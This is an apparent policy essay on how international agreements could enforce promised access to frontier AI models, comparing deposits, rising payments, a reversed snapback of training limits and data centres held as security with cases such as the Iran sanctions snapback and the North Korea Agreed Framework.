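Something like this happened in aviation. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving to the new 737 MAX needed training in a flight simulator. Boeing then worked hard to persuade regulators that they didn't. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that the manuals barely mentioned pushed their noses down. The contract gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid simulator training, though it had other reasons too, and better training might not have saved either flight.

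Penalties can also improve safety by encouraging developers to look for flaws early, since a developer that finds a flaw six months before the deadline owes no penalty for it. An incumbent that expects trouble can promise a later date or an older model. These precautions make last-minute dilemmas rarer but can't eliminate them, because some dangers appear only when outsiders begin using a model. The Amazon researchers, for example, got past Fable 5's safeguards after its release.

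### Extensions of time

Construction contracts let a builder who hits unexpected rock ask for more time. The builder has to notify the client promptly and show how many days the rock delayed the work. An access agreement could similarly allow an incumbent more time to fix a safety problem. The incumbent would give a tribunal its test results, and independent inspectors would try to reproduce the danger. If they succeeded, the tribunal would suspend the penalty for as long as a fix should take.

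The incumbent could easily abuse this. A determined tester can usually find some way to misuse a frontier model, so an incumbent that wants a flaw can usually find one. It can then fix the flaw slowly, or withhold the evidence because publishing it would teach others how to exploit the model. The tribunal can refuse to grant time without evidence if it has inspectors whom the incumbent trusts with secrets. The tribunal can also ask whether the model adds any danger beyond what models already on sale allow. In June 2026 the vulnerabilities in Fable 5 seem not to have added any, at least by Anthropic's account.

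An even simpler check is whether the incumbent's own users have the model. If it is too dangerous for foreign hospitals and banks, it should usually be too dangerous for domestic ones. There will be exceptions, such as a short head start for people who repair vulnerable software. An incumbent could exploit such an exception by labelling much of its economy "trusted", or by secretly using the model in its armed forces.

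Excluded states could use the same tricks here as with a deposit, such as holding up a permit. English courts have long held that a client who causes a delay cannot claim liquidated damages for it, and that the client can lose the right to them altogether if the contract does not provide for extra time.

### Payment or a substitute

The parties could set a lower charge for delays with a proven cause instead of granting free extensions. Suppose enforcement is certain, a month's delay is worth $2 billion to the incumbent, and the penalty for an unexcused month is $4 billion. With free extensions, an incumbent that invents an excuse gains $2 billion if the tribunal believes it and loses $2 billion if not, so lying is profitable on average when the chance of being believed is above one half. Charging $1 billion for an excused month raises that threshold to two thirds, and charging $2 billion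 removes any gain from lying.

A charge of $2 billion would also put no pressure on an honest incumbent to release a dangerous model, if it really was gaining $2 billion a month from the delay. If it had also withdrawn the model from its own users, it would gain much less, and the charge would push it to release the model early. The charge should therefore depend on who can use the model. An incumbent that withholds it from everyone could owe little or nothing, while one that uses it at home pays in full.

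The party that owes access could still choose to pay the penalty and keep delaying, particularly if its gain from delay grows faster than the penalty. The excluded state's government might come to prefer the monthly payment to a model that mostly benefits private companies, and stop pressing for delivery.

The incumbent could supply something safer while it fixes the flaw, such as the previous model or a version with the dangerous abilities blocked. If the worry is cyberattacks, it could use the new model to find weaknesses in the excluded state's own systems and report them. Such substitutes would preserve much of the benefit for some users and very little for others. An incumbent might then never supply the promised model, so the penalty should fall only in proportion to what inspectors think the substitute is worth, and return to its full rate after a few months. An excluded state might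 also turn down a good substitute because it would rather have the money.

All these arrangements require someone to decide whether a delay was justified. The parties could avoid that dispute by agreeing that the incumbent pays a charge for as long as the restrictions last, whether or not it has broken a promise.

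## Benefit-sharing that grows while restrictions last

Under a rising share, the incumbent starts paying on the day the restrictions take effect, rather than after a missed delivery date, and pays more each month until they end. Nobody has to prove a breach, only that the restrictions are still in force. An incumbent with a sound safety reason for keeping the restrictions also pays, to compensate the other states for what they are giving up.

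### A charge that overtakes the gain

Let *s*₀ be the monthly rate at which payments begin and *r* the amount by which that rate rises each month. After *t* months the incumbent is paying at the rate

*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ + *rt*,

and its payments so far add up to *s*₀*t* + ½*rt*². If keeping the restrictions is worth *g* a month to the incumbent, the rate catches up with the gain after (*g* − *s*₀)/*r* months. The total catches up after twice as long.

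Suppose, as before, that *g* is $2 billion. The charge starts at $1 billion a month, rises by $0.25 billion each month and accrues daily.

| Time since the start | Monthly rate ($bn) | Total paid ($bn) | Total gain ($bn) | Net result for the incumbent ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 4 months | 2 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 10.5 | 12 | +1.5 |
| 8 months | 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
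| 12 months | 4 | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| 24 months | 7 | 96 | 48 | −48 |

The charge overtakes the gain after four months and cancels the earlier surplus after eight. An incumbent that cares only about money would therefore keep the restrictions for four months and then deliver, with a net gain of $2 billion. Starting the charge low leaves short delays profitable. That may be acceptable if most short delays happen in good faith, but four months is longer than the time between Mythos 5 and its successor.

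A steeper rise in the charge shortens the period in which delay is profitable. If the charge rose by $1 billion a month, it would overtake the gain after one month, and the incumbent's surplus would never exceed $0.5 billion. Starting the charge at $2 billion would remove the surplus, but the incumbent would then be paying out the full value of its lead from the first day and might not sign. All these figures assume that the incumbent pays. If it had an even chance of escaping each payment, the expected charge under the original schedule would take a year to catch up with the gain and two years to cancel the surplus.

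### Small steps and small stakes

Schelling recommends punishments that start mild and grow more severe with time. For example, a landlord can get rid of a tenant more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict him. The landlord only has to act once, while the harm is still minor, and the tenant then determines how bad it gets by deciding how long to stay. Similarly, if an excluded state's share of the benefits grows while restrictions last, the state doesn't have to bring itself to start a confrontation in the tenth month.

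An American foreign aid law shows what can go wrong when a threat isn't split into smaller ones. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) describes the law, passed in 1962, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that took over American companies' property without proper compensation. The United States used it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the local facilities of three oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the rest, since it had no more aid to lose.

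But small steps also help the party under threat. Schelling points out that if the punishment can only be imposed all at once, that party can proceed in steps too small to trigger it. A party can stall in the same way, through delays that are each too short to trigger a large penalty, and a charge that accrues daily is a good way to counter this.

Another reason to start small is that the two sides don't yet know whether they can trust each other. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a partnership in which each side is unsure of the other and they choose together how much to stake. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that the stakes generally begin low and grow in the best equilibria. Unreliable partners then reveal themselves quickly, and reliable ones can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. A grant abstract on Grantome, a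 database of research funding, gives arms-reduction treaties as an example, because a country that disarmed all at once would face disaster if the other side cheated.

Suppose an excluded state thinks there is a 60% chance that the incumbent is reliable. Under a full agreement, it would gain 50 if the incumbent is reliable and lose 100 if the incumbent cheats, so it expects to lose 10 and refuses. If it first tries an agreement a tenth of the size, it expects to lose only 1. If the trial exposes any cheat, the state enters the full agreement only with a reliable incumbent, which adds an expected gain of 30.

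This works only if a cheat prefers a small gain now to a larger one later. If the stakes jump tenfold after the trial, a cheat will behave well until then, so the stakes have to rise gradually. An AI incumbent whose lead compounds has an unusually strong reason to wait. An incumbent that promptly pays $1 billion a month has not shown that it will pay $7 billion.

### Why rewards move towards the end

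In 2006 the Russian government withdrew environmental approval from Sakhalin-II, an oil and gas project on which Shell and two Japanese companies had already spent billions. The companies soon agreed to sell a controlling stake to Gazprom, the state gas company. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022), most observers saw this as a textbook case of hold-up, in which a government breaks its promise to investors after they have spent their money.

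Thomas and Worrall modeled how a company might protect itself from a government when no court can help. Each year the company decides how much to invest, and the government can seize that year's output. If it does, the company never invests there again. Both can do better if the company pays the government little at first and more later than if it pays a constant share of the profits.

Suppose, to simplify, that the company promises the government 30 over three years, and that seizing the output is worth 12 to the government in any year. If the company pays 10 each year, only 10 remains in the last year, so the government seizes the output. If it pays the same total as 4, 10 and 16, the amount still to come is 30, then 26, then 16, so the government always does better by waiting.

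The published version, Thomas and Worrall (1994), shows that investment starts too low and increases over time, while the company's expected future returns decline. If the government is patient enough, investment eventually reaches the efficient level.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, found the same pattern in a much wider range of relationships, including jobs and loans. In these relationships, an agent can break the current agreement, while a principal has to honour it but can decline to make another. Where the temptation to cheat matters, every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually reaches the terms that are best for the agent, though this takes longer if the principal started with more bargaining power.

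An excluded state can be treated as the agent, since it can train a forbidden model in secret. A rising share suits this case because the state always has more to look forward to than it has already received. How much this matters depends on what the state could do alone. Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, found that payments to a government that can seize a project may be concentrated early or late. A government with poor technology is less tempted to take over, but it has a weaker claim to a large share. Likewise, a country with no hope of building frontier AI needs little inducement to keep its promise and may not be offered much.

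### When the payer is the one tempted to default

The incumbent can break the agreement too, and a rising share gives it less reason to comply as time passes, because it shares little at the start and owes the most at the end. In the three-year example, the company has to hand over 16 in the last year, when it has nothing more to gain from the government. Thomas and Worrall recognise that if the company put off its payments too long, it would walk away when they came due, so payments can be postponed only to the point where the company would just break even from then on.

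A rising charge gives the incumbent a reason to end the payments, which it can do by delivering the promised access or by defaulting. Since both end the payments, the size of the charge doesn't affect which it chooses. Suppose the excluded states would need six months after a default to restart their own training runs. Defaulting would then let the incumbent keep $12 billion in gains that it would lose by delivering, so deterring a default requires that it lose at least $12 billion by defaulting.

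The incumbent could build up that sum in escrow by paying in a fixed $4 billion a month while the holder pays out the rising amounts in the table. The incumbent would get any remaining balance back on delivery. The balance would peak at $18 billion after a year, but it would be below $12 billion for the first five months and the last five, reaching zero at the end of the second year. The parties would therefore need a separate $12 billion deposit that stayed in place until delivery.

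That deposit also gives the incumbent a future benefit. Ray conjectures that when several parties can renege on an agreement, its terms come to suit those parties as a group in the long run. By that logic, the excluded state should get a growing share, and the incumbent should get its deposit back at the end.

Renegotiation could undo this. Ray notes that if the parties renegotiate every period with the same relative bargaining power, the terms stay constant and nobody can rely on a larger reward later. An AI incumbent would probably have more bargaining power each time, so it might well ask for a lower rate just as the charge became burdensome.

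### Fuel oil and two reactors for North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which promised North Korea yearly compensation while it waited for a larger benefit. North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium, and to dismantle them later. The United States promised to organise the supply of two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, it would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy North Korea was giving up.

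The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium called KEDO to build the reactors and supply the oil. KEDO estimated that the reactors would cost about $4.6 billion. South Korea and Japan took on most of that cost, and the United States paid for most of the oil.

Both sides contributed to the delays. North Korea at first objected to a South Korean reactor design. Work stopped for months after a North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea in September 1996. The donors took until 1998 to agree on how to divide the cost, and Congress was slow to fund the oil, so shipments often came late. In 2000 North Korea pulled out workers in a dispute over wages. It also put off inspections required before the main nuclear parts could arrive. Builders poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002.

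In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. KEDO suspended the oil shipments from December, and within weeks North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor, then expelled the inspectors. It declared its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. KEDO abandoned the reactors in 2006, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon that October.

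North Korea was due the same 500,000 tons of oil a year whether the first reactor was on time or five years late. The oil never cost the United States as much as $100 million a year. Postponing a $4.6 billion project for a year saves about $230 million at 5% interest, but most of that saving went to South Korea and Japan, while the United States bought the oil. So the payments put little pressure on anyone to build faster. Some American officials reportedly expected the North Korean government to collapse before the reactors were due, which is a good reason to be suspicious of generous promises that don't fall due for years.

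A rising oil bill might have hurried the donors, but it would also have compensated North Korea for delays it caused itself, through its labour dispute and its refusal of inspections. Any charge that ignores fault has this problem. The parties can avoid it by stopping the rate from rising while the recipient is causing the delay, but then someone has to decide who is at fault. Congress, which was reluctant to pay for 500,000 tons, probably wouldn't have paid for more either, so the agreement might have collapsed sooner.

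### Money, computing power or access to models

An incumbent could owe a rising share of revenue, of computing power or of access to its models. Money is the easiest to count and the hardest to take back. A share of revenue also keeps pace with an expanding industry, which a fixed sum does not. If AI companies in the incumbent's country earned $20 billion a month, a 5% share would come to $1 billion, and adding 1.25 percentage points a month would reproduce the schedule in the table. If their revenue doubled, so would the charge. But the share would reach 35% after two years, and long before that the companies would be looking for ways to book their AI revenue as something else. (The Windfall Clause, under which developers would pledge part of any extreme profits, also depends on a definition of what counts.)

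Dennis and colleagues include equity in AI companies among the ways to share proceeds. Transferring a few more shares each month would avoid the argument over revenue, and the shares would gain value if delay made the companies richer. The drawback is that an excluded state with a large holding would profit from the companies' lead.

Computing power is closer to what the excluded states gave up. An incumbent could offer a growing number of hours on its chips. Perhaps it would allow customers only to run existing models, since training new ones might help them break the restrictions. The agreement should measure these hours by the work the chips can do, because an old chip gets less done in an hour as models grow. The incumbent can easily cut off computing power on its own territory, and its companies will want the hours too when chips are scarce.

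Justen notes in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that a provider can restrict model access by offering models one to three generations old, limiting how fast they run, or limiting how many copies run at once. The incumbent could relax each of these limits on a timetable, for example by starting two generations behind and closing the gap over a year. Unlike money, model access reduces what the incumbent gains from delay as well as penalizing it, because rivals already have a recent model. However, an incumbent that is stalling on access will probably stall on the timetable too. Money is therefore better for the part of the share that must arrive whatever happens, with model access as a supplement.

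### When the payments are worth more than the access

A state that receives a larger payment each month the restrictions last may stop wanting them to end. Suppose the end of the restrictions, and the access that comes with it, is worth $1.5 billion a month to the excluded state. The payments in the table exceed that after two months. For the next two months both governments do better by leaving the restrictions in place, even though the excluded state's researchers, companies and hospitals are still waiting for the models. After the fourth month the incumbent wants to deliver and the excluded state has a reason to obstruct it, for instance by disputing whether the model meets the specification.

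To avoid this, the incumbent has to pay more than *g* while the excluded state receives less than *v*. A single payment can do both only if access is worth more to the excluded state than withholding it is worth to the incumbent. If *v* were $3 billion, the parties could cap the charge at $2.5 billion. If *v* is only $1.5 billion, they have to send part of the money elsewhere. The incumbent might pay $3 billion a month, with $1.2 billion going to the excluded state and the rest to a charity or an international fund. The excluded state would then be undercompensated while it waited, which is unfair, but it would still have a reason to want access delivered.

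These calculations treat the excluded state as one party, but its government may value access differently from its people. The finance ministry receives the payments, while the lack of access harms laboratories and businesses that may have little influence, particularly after some of their best people have moved abroad. Paying them part of the money directly would help compensate them, but it would also give them less reason to want the restrictions ended.

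The incumbent's judgement becomes unreliable in the opposite direction once the charge exceeds its gain from the restrictions, because it then has a reason to declare them unnecessary even if they are still preventing something dangerous. Neither side should make the final decision on when it is safe to lift them.

Justen warns that states may speed up their AI programmes before an agreement is signed to gain bargaining power, if they expect to be paid for slowing down. Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, which let chemical plants in developing countries earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas produced as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some plants appear to have made more of it to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. An access agreement could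 reduce this incentive by basing each state's share on its population, or on the size of its AI programme at a date before the talks began.

The parties could also give the excluded state a bonus when the restrictions end, reduced by $1 billion for each month the restrictions last. If the state was receiving $2 billion a month, another month of restrictions would then bring it a net $1 billion, less than the $1.5 billion that access is worth to it. If the incumbent kept the money deducted from the bonus, it would save $1 billion for every month it stalled. It should therefore pay the full bonus into escrow at the start, and the escrow holder should give a charity whatever the excluded state loses.

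## Snapback and its reversal against incumbents

Deposits, fines and rising payments all cost a stalling incumbent money. A government that expects AI to make it far richer may be willing to pay, but would find limits on training its next model harder to accept. Such limits could take effect through a snapback, a rule under which lifted restrictions return automatically unless someone decides to keep them lifted. The best-known example is in Resolution 2231, in which the United Nations Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers.

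### A veto that restores sanctions

Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments worried that they could not restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions.

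The negotiators solved this by changing what the Council would vote on. Under the resolution (UN 2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted it, the old sanctions came back after the 30 days. A veto would now restore the sanctions instead of blocking them, and Britain, France and the United States each had one.

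The state that gave notice could also stop the process by reporting that the problem had been resolved, so Iran had a month to make an offer. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed.

The snapback was set to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most other Council members replied that a state outside the deal had no right to use it, and they continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

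### The snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the snapback provision was due to expire. France argued that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded every limit in the deal. The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious talks.

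On 19 September only four members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained, according to the UN summary of the meeting. It failed for lack of votes, so nobody needed to veto it. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Under the usual procedure, the nine members who voted against the resolution would have been just enough to pass new sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

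Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, so they denied that it had happened. According to a UN summary of a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia's representative argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the snapback by breaking the deal. Both countries also maintain that all UN measures against Iran ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

Russia and China have had more success in blocking enforcement. The snapback revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations, but the Security Council has to appoint the experts by consensus. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected all eight candidates proposed in April, and that the committee had no chair and could not work. Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring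 of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports that on 17 September eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The mandate ended before the Council had appointed the panel.

Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback, and the United States had kept most of its own in place since 2018. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions that a team run by Western governments could take over the monitoring, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea. By October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

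So the sanctions are in force for some countries and not for others, and Iran has ways round them. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the US Treasury found about $14.7 billion of financial activity, from January 2025 to August 2026, that may be linked to Iran's shadow banking. Some of the suspected routes began at banks in mainland China. (These findings concern American sanctions, but the UN's have the same problem.)

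The snapback also has not brought Iran back into compliance. In late October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council that Iran still would not let inspectors verify its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and another war began in 2026, so we can't tell what the sanctions would have achieved by themselves.

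The snapback is still a good model for handling a decision that one party fears another will obstruct. The agreement should make the outcome the first party wants the default. Resolution 2231 did this for the sanctions but not for the people who were to monitor them, and Russia and China took advantage of that gap.

### Reversing the default

A reversed snapback would limit the incumbents' own AI development if they failed to deliver promised access. Suppose they promise access by 1 March. If inspectors have not certified it by then, a 30-day period begins. The limits take effect when that period ends unless the excluded states vote to delay them. Each vote delays the limits by at most 60 days, and the excluded states have to vote again to extend the delay.

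Normally an excluded state has to start a dispute each time an incumbent postpones delivery. With a reversed snapback, the incumbent has to ask for more time and give a convincing reason. An incumbent with a real safety problem can show its test results to the excluded states and will often get the extension.

A missing certificate is also a clearer trigger than one state's belief that another has broken the deal. The incumbents could still attack the certification process, as Russia and China did by rejecting experts. The parties should therefore appoint and fund the inspectors before anyone halts a training run, and keep them in office until replacements arrive.

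If all the excluded states must agree to wait, any one of them can block an extension, either to extract a bribe or because it misjudges the evidence. If there are twenty states and each has an independent 95% chance of accepting an honest request for more time, the chance that all of them accept is 36%. A two-thirds majority would almost always accept, but a stalling incumbent could then win over fourteen states with early access and leave the other six with nothing. Requiring a larger majority for each further extension would be a reasonable compromise, since honest delays are usually short.

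### Limits that could revert

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, sets several limits that a reversed snapback could use. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used in training. It requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and it limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

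These limits also apply to the United States and China, so an incumbent that stalled would have no further freedom to lose. A reversed snapback is useful only if the incumbents start with more freedom than everyone else. The agreement could take that extra freedom away in three ways.

The simplest approach is to let an exemption expire. The draft allows exemptions from the cap for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An access agreement could add a much broader one, letting incumbents develop frontier models as long as they share them on time. If they missed the deadline, they would fall under the same cap as the excluded states, which is easy to defend as fair. But the change would be drastic, because the cap would rule out training even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computation as the cap allows. A government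 facing such a sudden loss would look hard for a way to avoid it.

Lowering the incumbents' cap in steps would make the first penalty milder. In the invented schedule below, the incumbents may use up to 10²⁷ FLOP per training run while the excluded states may use up to 10²⁴, and the incumbents' cap halves with each month of delay. The last column adjusts for better algorithms, based on an estimate cited in the draft that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

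| Months late | Incumbents' cap as a multiple of the excluded states' cap | The same, adjusted for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 548 |
| 3 | 125 | 165 |
| 6 | 16 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 |

If that estimate holds, a cap has to fall by almost 9% a month just to stop the incumbents' models from improving. If it fell by only 5% a month, it would look like a penalty, but their models would keep getting better. The cap also has to cover runs already under way, or developers would start their largest ones just before the deadline.

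The third option is to let development licences lapse. Under the draft, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve each run above 10²² FLOP in writing, at the facility where it will take place. The agreement could add that no approval is valid while access is overdue, unless an inspector chosen by the excluded states also signs. This would be easy to add because inspectors already check each of these runs. However, the inspectors see the training code and data, which incumbents would be reluctant to show to more countries. Lapsed licences would also stop many smaller projects unrelated to the dispute.

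Any of these options would require changing one clause in the draft. It lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. The default therefore favours the incumbents, because either could block approval of a limit meant to punish it and let the limit lapse.

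Finke's survey of eight existing treaties helps explain why adjusting a limit is better than threatening the whole agreement. None of the treaties has terms for when it should end altogether, but several have dates on which the parties must renew or may leave. Finke distinguishes conditions that end an AI agreement from conditions that only relax it, and imagines a training cap that rises in stages as the risks come under control. A reversed snapback could lower the same cap in stages when access is late.

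Finke notes that fixed dates have good precedents but don't reflect risk. That flaw matters less when missing the date leads to tighter limits, because the mistake then slows progress rather than reducing safety. Finke also expects lobbying to concentrate on the renewal date and developers to prepare in advance for restrictions to end. Here, incumbents would probably prepare for restrictions to begin, by finishing as many models as they can before their exemption runs out.

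### Who would restrain the incumbents?

The sanctions could hurt Iran without its cooperation, because institutions such as European banks could freeze its money. A reversed snapback, by contrast, requires the United States to stop training runs in American data centres and China to stop them in Chinese ones. Russia and China have ignored restrictions on a partner, and a government has far more reason to ignore restrictions on itself.

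Governments find it much easier to apply an automatic change when it gives them more freedom, as an older treaty shows. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns of new battleships to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. The Americans would probably have been slower to comply if the treaty had instead required smaller guns.

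Suppose a halt in training would cost an incumbent $10 billion a month, and delay is still worth $2 billion a month to it. A 20% chance of the halt taking effect would then be enough to remove the gain from stalling. An escrow holder controls whether a deposit is forfeited, but the incumbent would have to impose the halt on itself, and it will do so only if refusing would cost it more than $10 billion a month. If nobody can stop its training from outside, it would mainly lose reputation by refusing, and reputation alone is probably not worth that much, particularly to a government that expects to be much stronger soon.

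Rivalry between the incumbents might help enforce the deadlines. If the United States missed its date while China met its own, only the American exemption would expire, and China would have a strong reason to insist on it. But the United States would be more likely to abandon the agreement than to fall behind China. If both exemptions expired together, neither country would fall behind the other, so each could accept the limits more easily. However, China would then be penalized for an American delay, and the two could agree to ignore the deadline.

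### Writing the restriction into domestic law

Before the agreement starts, an incumbent could pass a law that makes its developers' licences expire on the due date unless inspectors certify that it has provided the promised access. To stall, the government would then have to change the law instead of doing nothing. The draft treaty notes that the United States has restricted its own industries to carry out treaties before. Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

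The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an international inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI law would excuse almost any delay.

The American budget cuts of 2013 are a closer test of whether a government will let an automatic penalty fall on itself. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending by $1.2 trillion over about a decade if a committee of its members failed to agree on other savings. The cuts were meant to be unpleasant enough to force a deal, but the committee failed anyway. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, but they began in March 2013 and took about $85 billion from that year's budget. Congress then passed four laws that together raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021.

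A law can therefore make an unwelcome default take effect, at least for a while, when passing a new law is difficult. Even a few months of restrictions would be a serious penalty in AI. But in 2013 Congress was deadlocked over what should replace the cuts, whereas it would agree much more easily that American companies should not stop working because a foreign country's access was late.

If every developer in the country stood to lose its licence, they would all have reason to press the government to deliver the promised access, as the Lockerbie families did when Libya's payments to them depended on the United States lifting sanctions. But they might press for the law's repeal instead if that were easier. An excluded state should therefore want access to be simple to deliver and the law slow to change.

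Domestic law would be less reassuring in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. In either country, a law on commercial licences might not cover a secret military project, which is the kind of AI development an excluded state has most reason to fear.

### Control from outside

The restriction would be more credible if the incumbents did not have to impose it. The draft suggests hardware locks that would stop chips from working unless several parties kept renewing their permission. It also suggests switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips. Both ideas are meant to discourage withdrawal, but excluded states could use the locks in a reversed snapback if they held one of the keys. The switches would not protect those states if the United States and China were both stalling, because only those two countries would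 control them.

Few governments would let foreigners switch off the computers that run their hospitals or armed forces. They might accept a lock that blocked only large training runs, but the chips would need a secure way to distinguish training from running a finished model. The draft treats this as technology still to be developed and relies on inspectors with physical access in the meantime. An inspector can report a forbidden run but can't stop it. Cutting off the supply of new chips wouldn't require this technology, but the incumbent could keep training on the chips it already has.

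### Restrictions instead of access

Even a perfectly enforced reversed snapback would not give the excluded states a model. Their hospitals and companies would still be waiting, while the incumbents would have stopped improving their systems. An incumbent could also keep using the model it had withheld, and if it had already finished a successor, it might go several months under restrictions before it lost much.

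A limit on training still has some advantages over a fine. An incumbent loses more from the limit as AI becomes more valuable, so it can't outgrow the penalty as easily as it could a fixed sum of money. The limit also slows the growth of the incumbent's lead, so the incumbent gains less from further delay.

It also puts less pressure on developers to release dangerous models. If a model is unsafe to share, pausing work on a more powerful one is a sensible precaution. The incumbent would still need some training to fix the flaw, as Anthropic did when it built a new filter for Fable 5. The agreement should allow that work but require inspection, because a stalling developer would be tempted to describe much of its research as repairs.

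Some governments may come to prefer the restrictions, either because they consider frontier AI too dangerous for anyone or because they would rather see their rivals held back than get the rivals' models. Such a government could vote against every extension and dispute the certificate even when the access works. Inspectors, not the excluded states, should therefore decide whether the incumbents have delivered.

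Resolution 2231 contained another default that came closer to providing access. Iran needed approval to buy certain nuclear goods. A commission of the states in the deal reviewed each proposed sale, and if it recommended approval, the sale went ahead unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days. An AI agreement could treat an export licence as granted once inspectors had cleared a model, unless the incumbent persuaded a tribunal to block the licence within a few days. This might have helped Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, but it would not affect a developer that preferred not to offer its model abroad.

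## Data centres and supply inputs held by other states

An excluded state can send police to a data centre on its own soil, though it can't stop a training run in Virginia. American companies are building many data centres abroad, and both incumbents depend on machines, materials or components from other countries. In principle, a state could hold any of these as security for promised access, so it would not have to trust an incumbent to punish itself.

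### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has built something. Before a mining company commits to a country, it can choose among several, so a host government has to offer low taxes and other favours. Once the company has built a mine shaft and a railway, it can't move them. The host can then raise taxes, and the company will keep working as long as the mine earns more than it costs to run, even if it never recovers what it spent on construction. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as "transformed into hostages". The forced sale of Sakhalin-II followed this pattern.

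*Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that governments can no longer easily reopen contracts with foreign companies, because international investment agreements protect investors who don't want to renegotiate. Many of these agreements let a company take the host government to arbitration and claim compensation. An access agreement would therefore have to exempt the agreed seizure of a data centre from these protections. Otherwise a developer could forfeit its data centre for delivering access late, then recover its value from the excluded state that seized it.

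Vernon's argument also fits a mine better than a data centre. A copper mine can run for decades on the equipment it opened with, but a data centre's owner has to keep replacing its chips. The host therefore still needs the company, which can respond to mistreatment by refusing to send more chips.

Still, one large data centre would be about enough to secure two years of access in the earlier example. There, a month's delay is worth $2 billion, and a holder with a 90% chance of enforcing the forfeit needs $53 billion. Each gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs at least $50 billion, including the servers, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

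### Chips as hostages

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit AI chips abroad and keep using them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Such a deposit costs the owner much less than a cash deposit of the same value, because the chips keep earning money.

Patell and Guest refer to a similar idea in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which proposes neutral data centres run by a third country or an international body and monitored by both parties. These centres are mainly meant to let one state check another's AI work without learning its secrets. They also make a state's commitment more credible, because a state that keeps some of its chips there can't leave the agreement with all its computing power. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move chips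 to neutral territory gradually and in step with one another.

They doubt that hosting a verification site would give a country much diplomatic or military power. They also recommend putting sites in several countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. A host that holds chips as security for promised access needs some of that power, but only after an agreed trigger.

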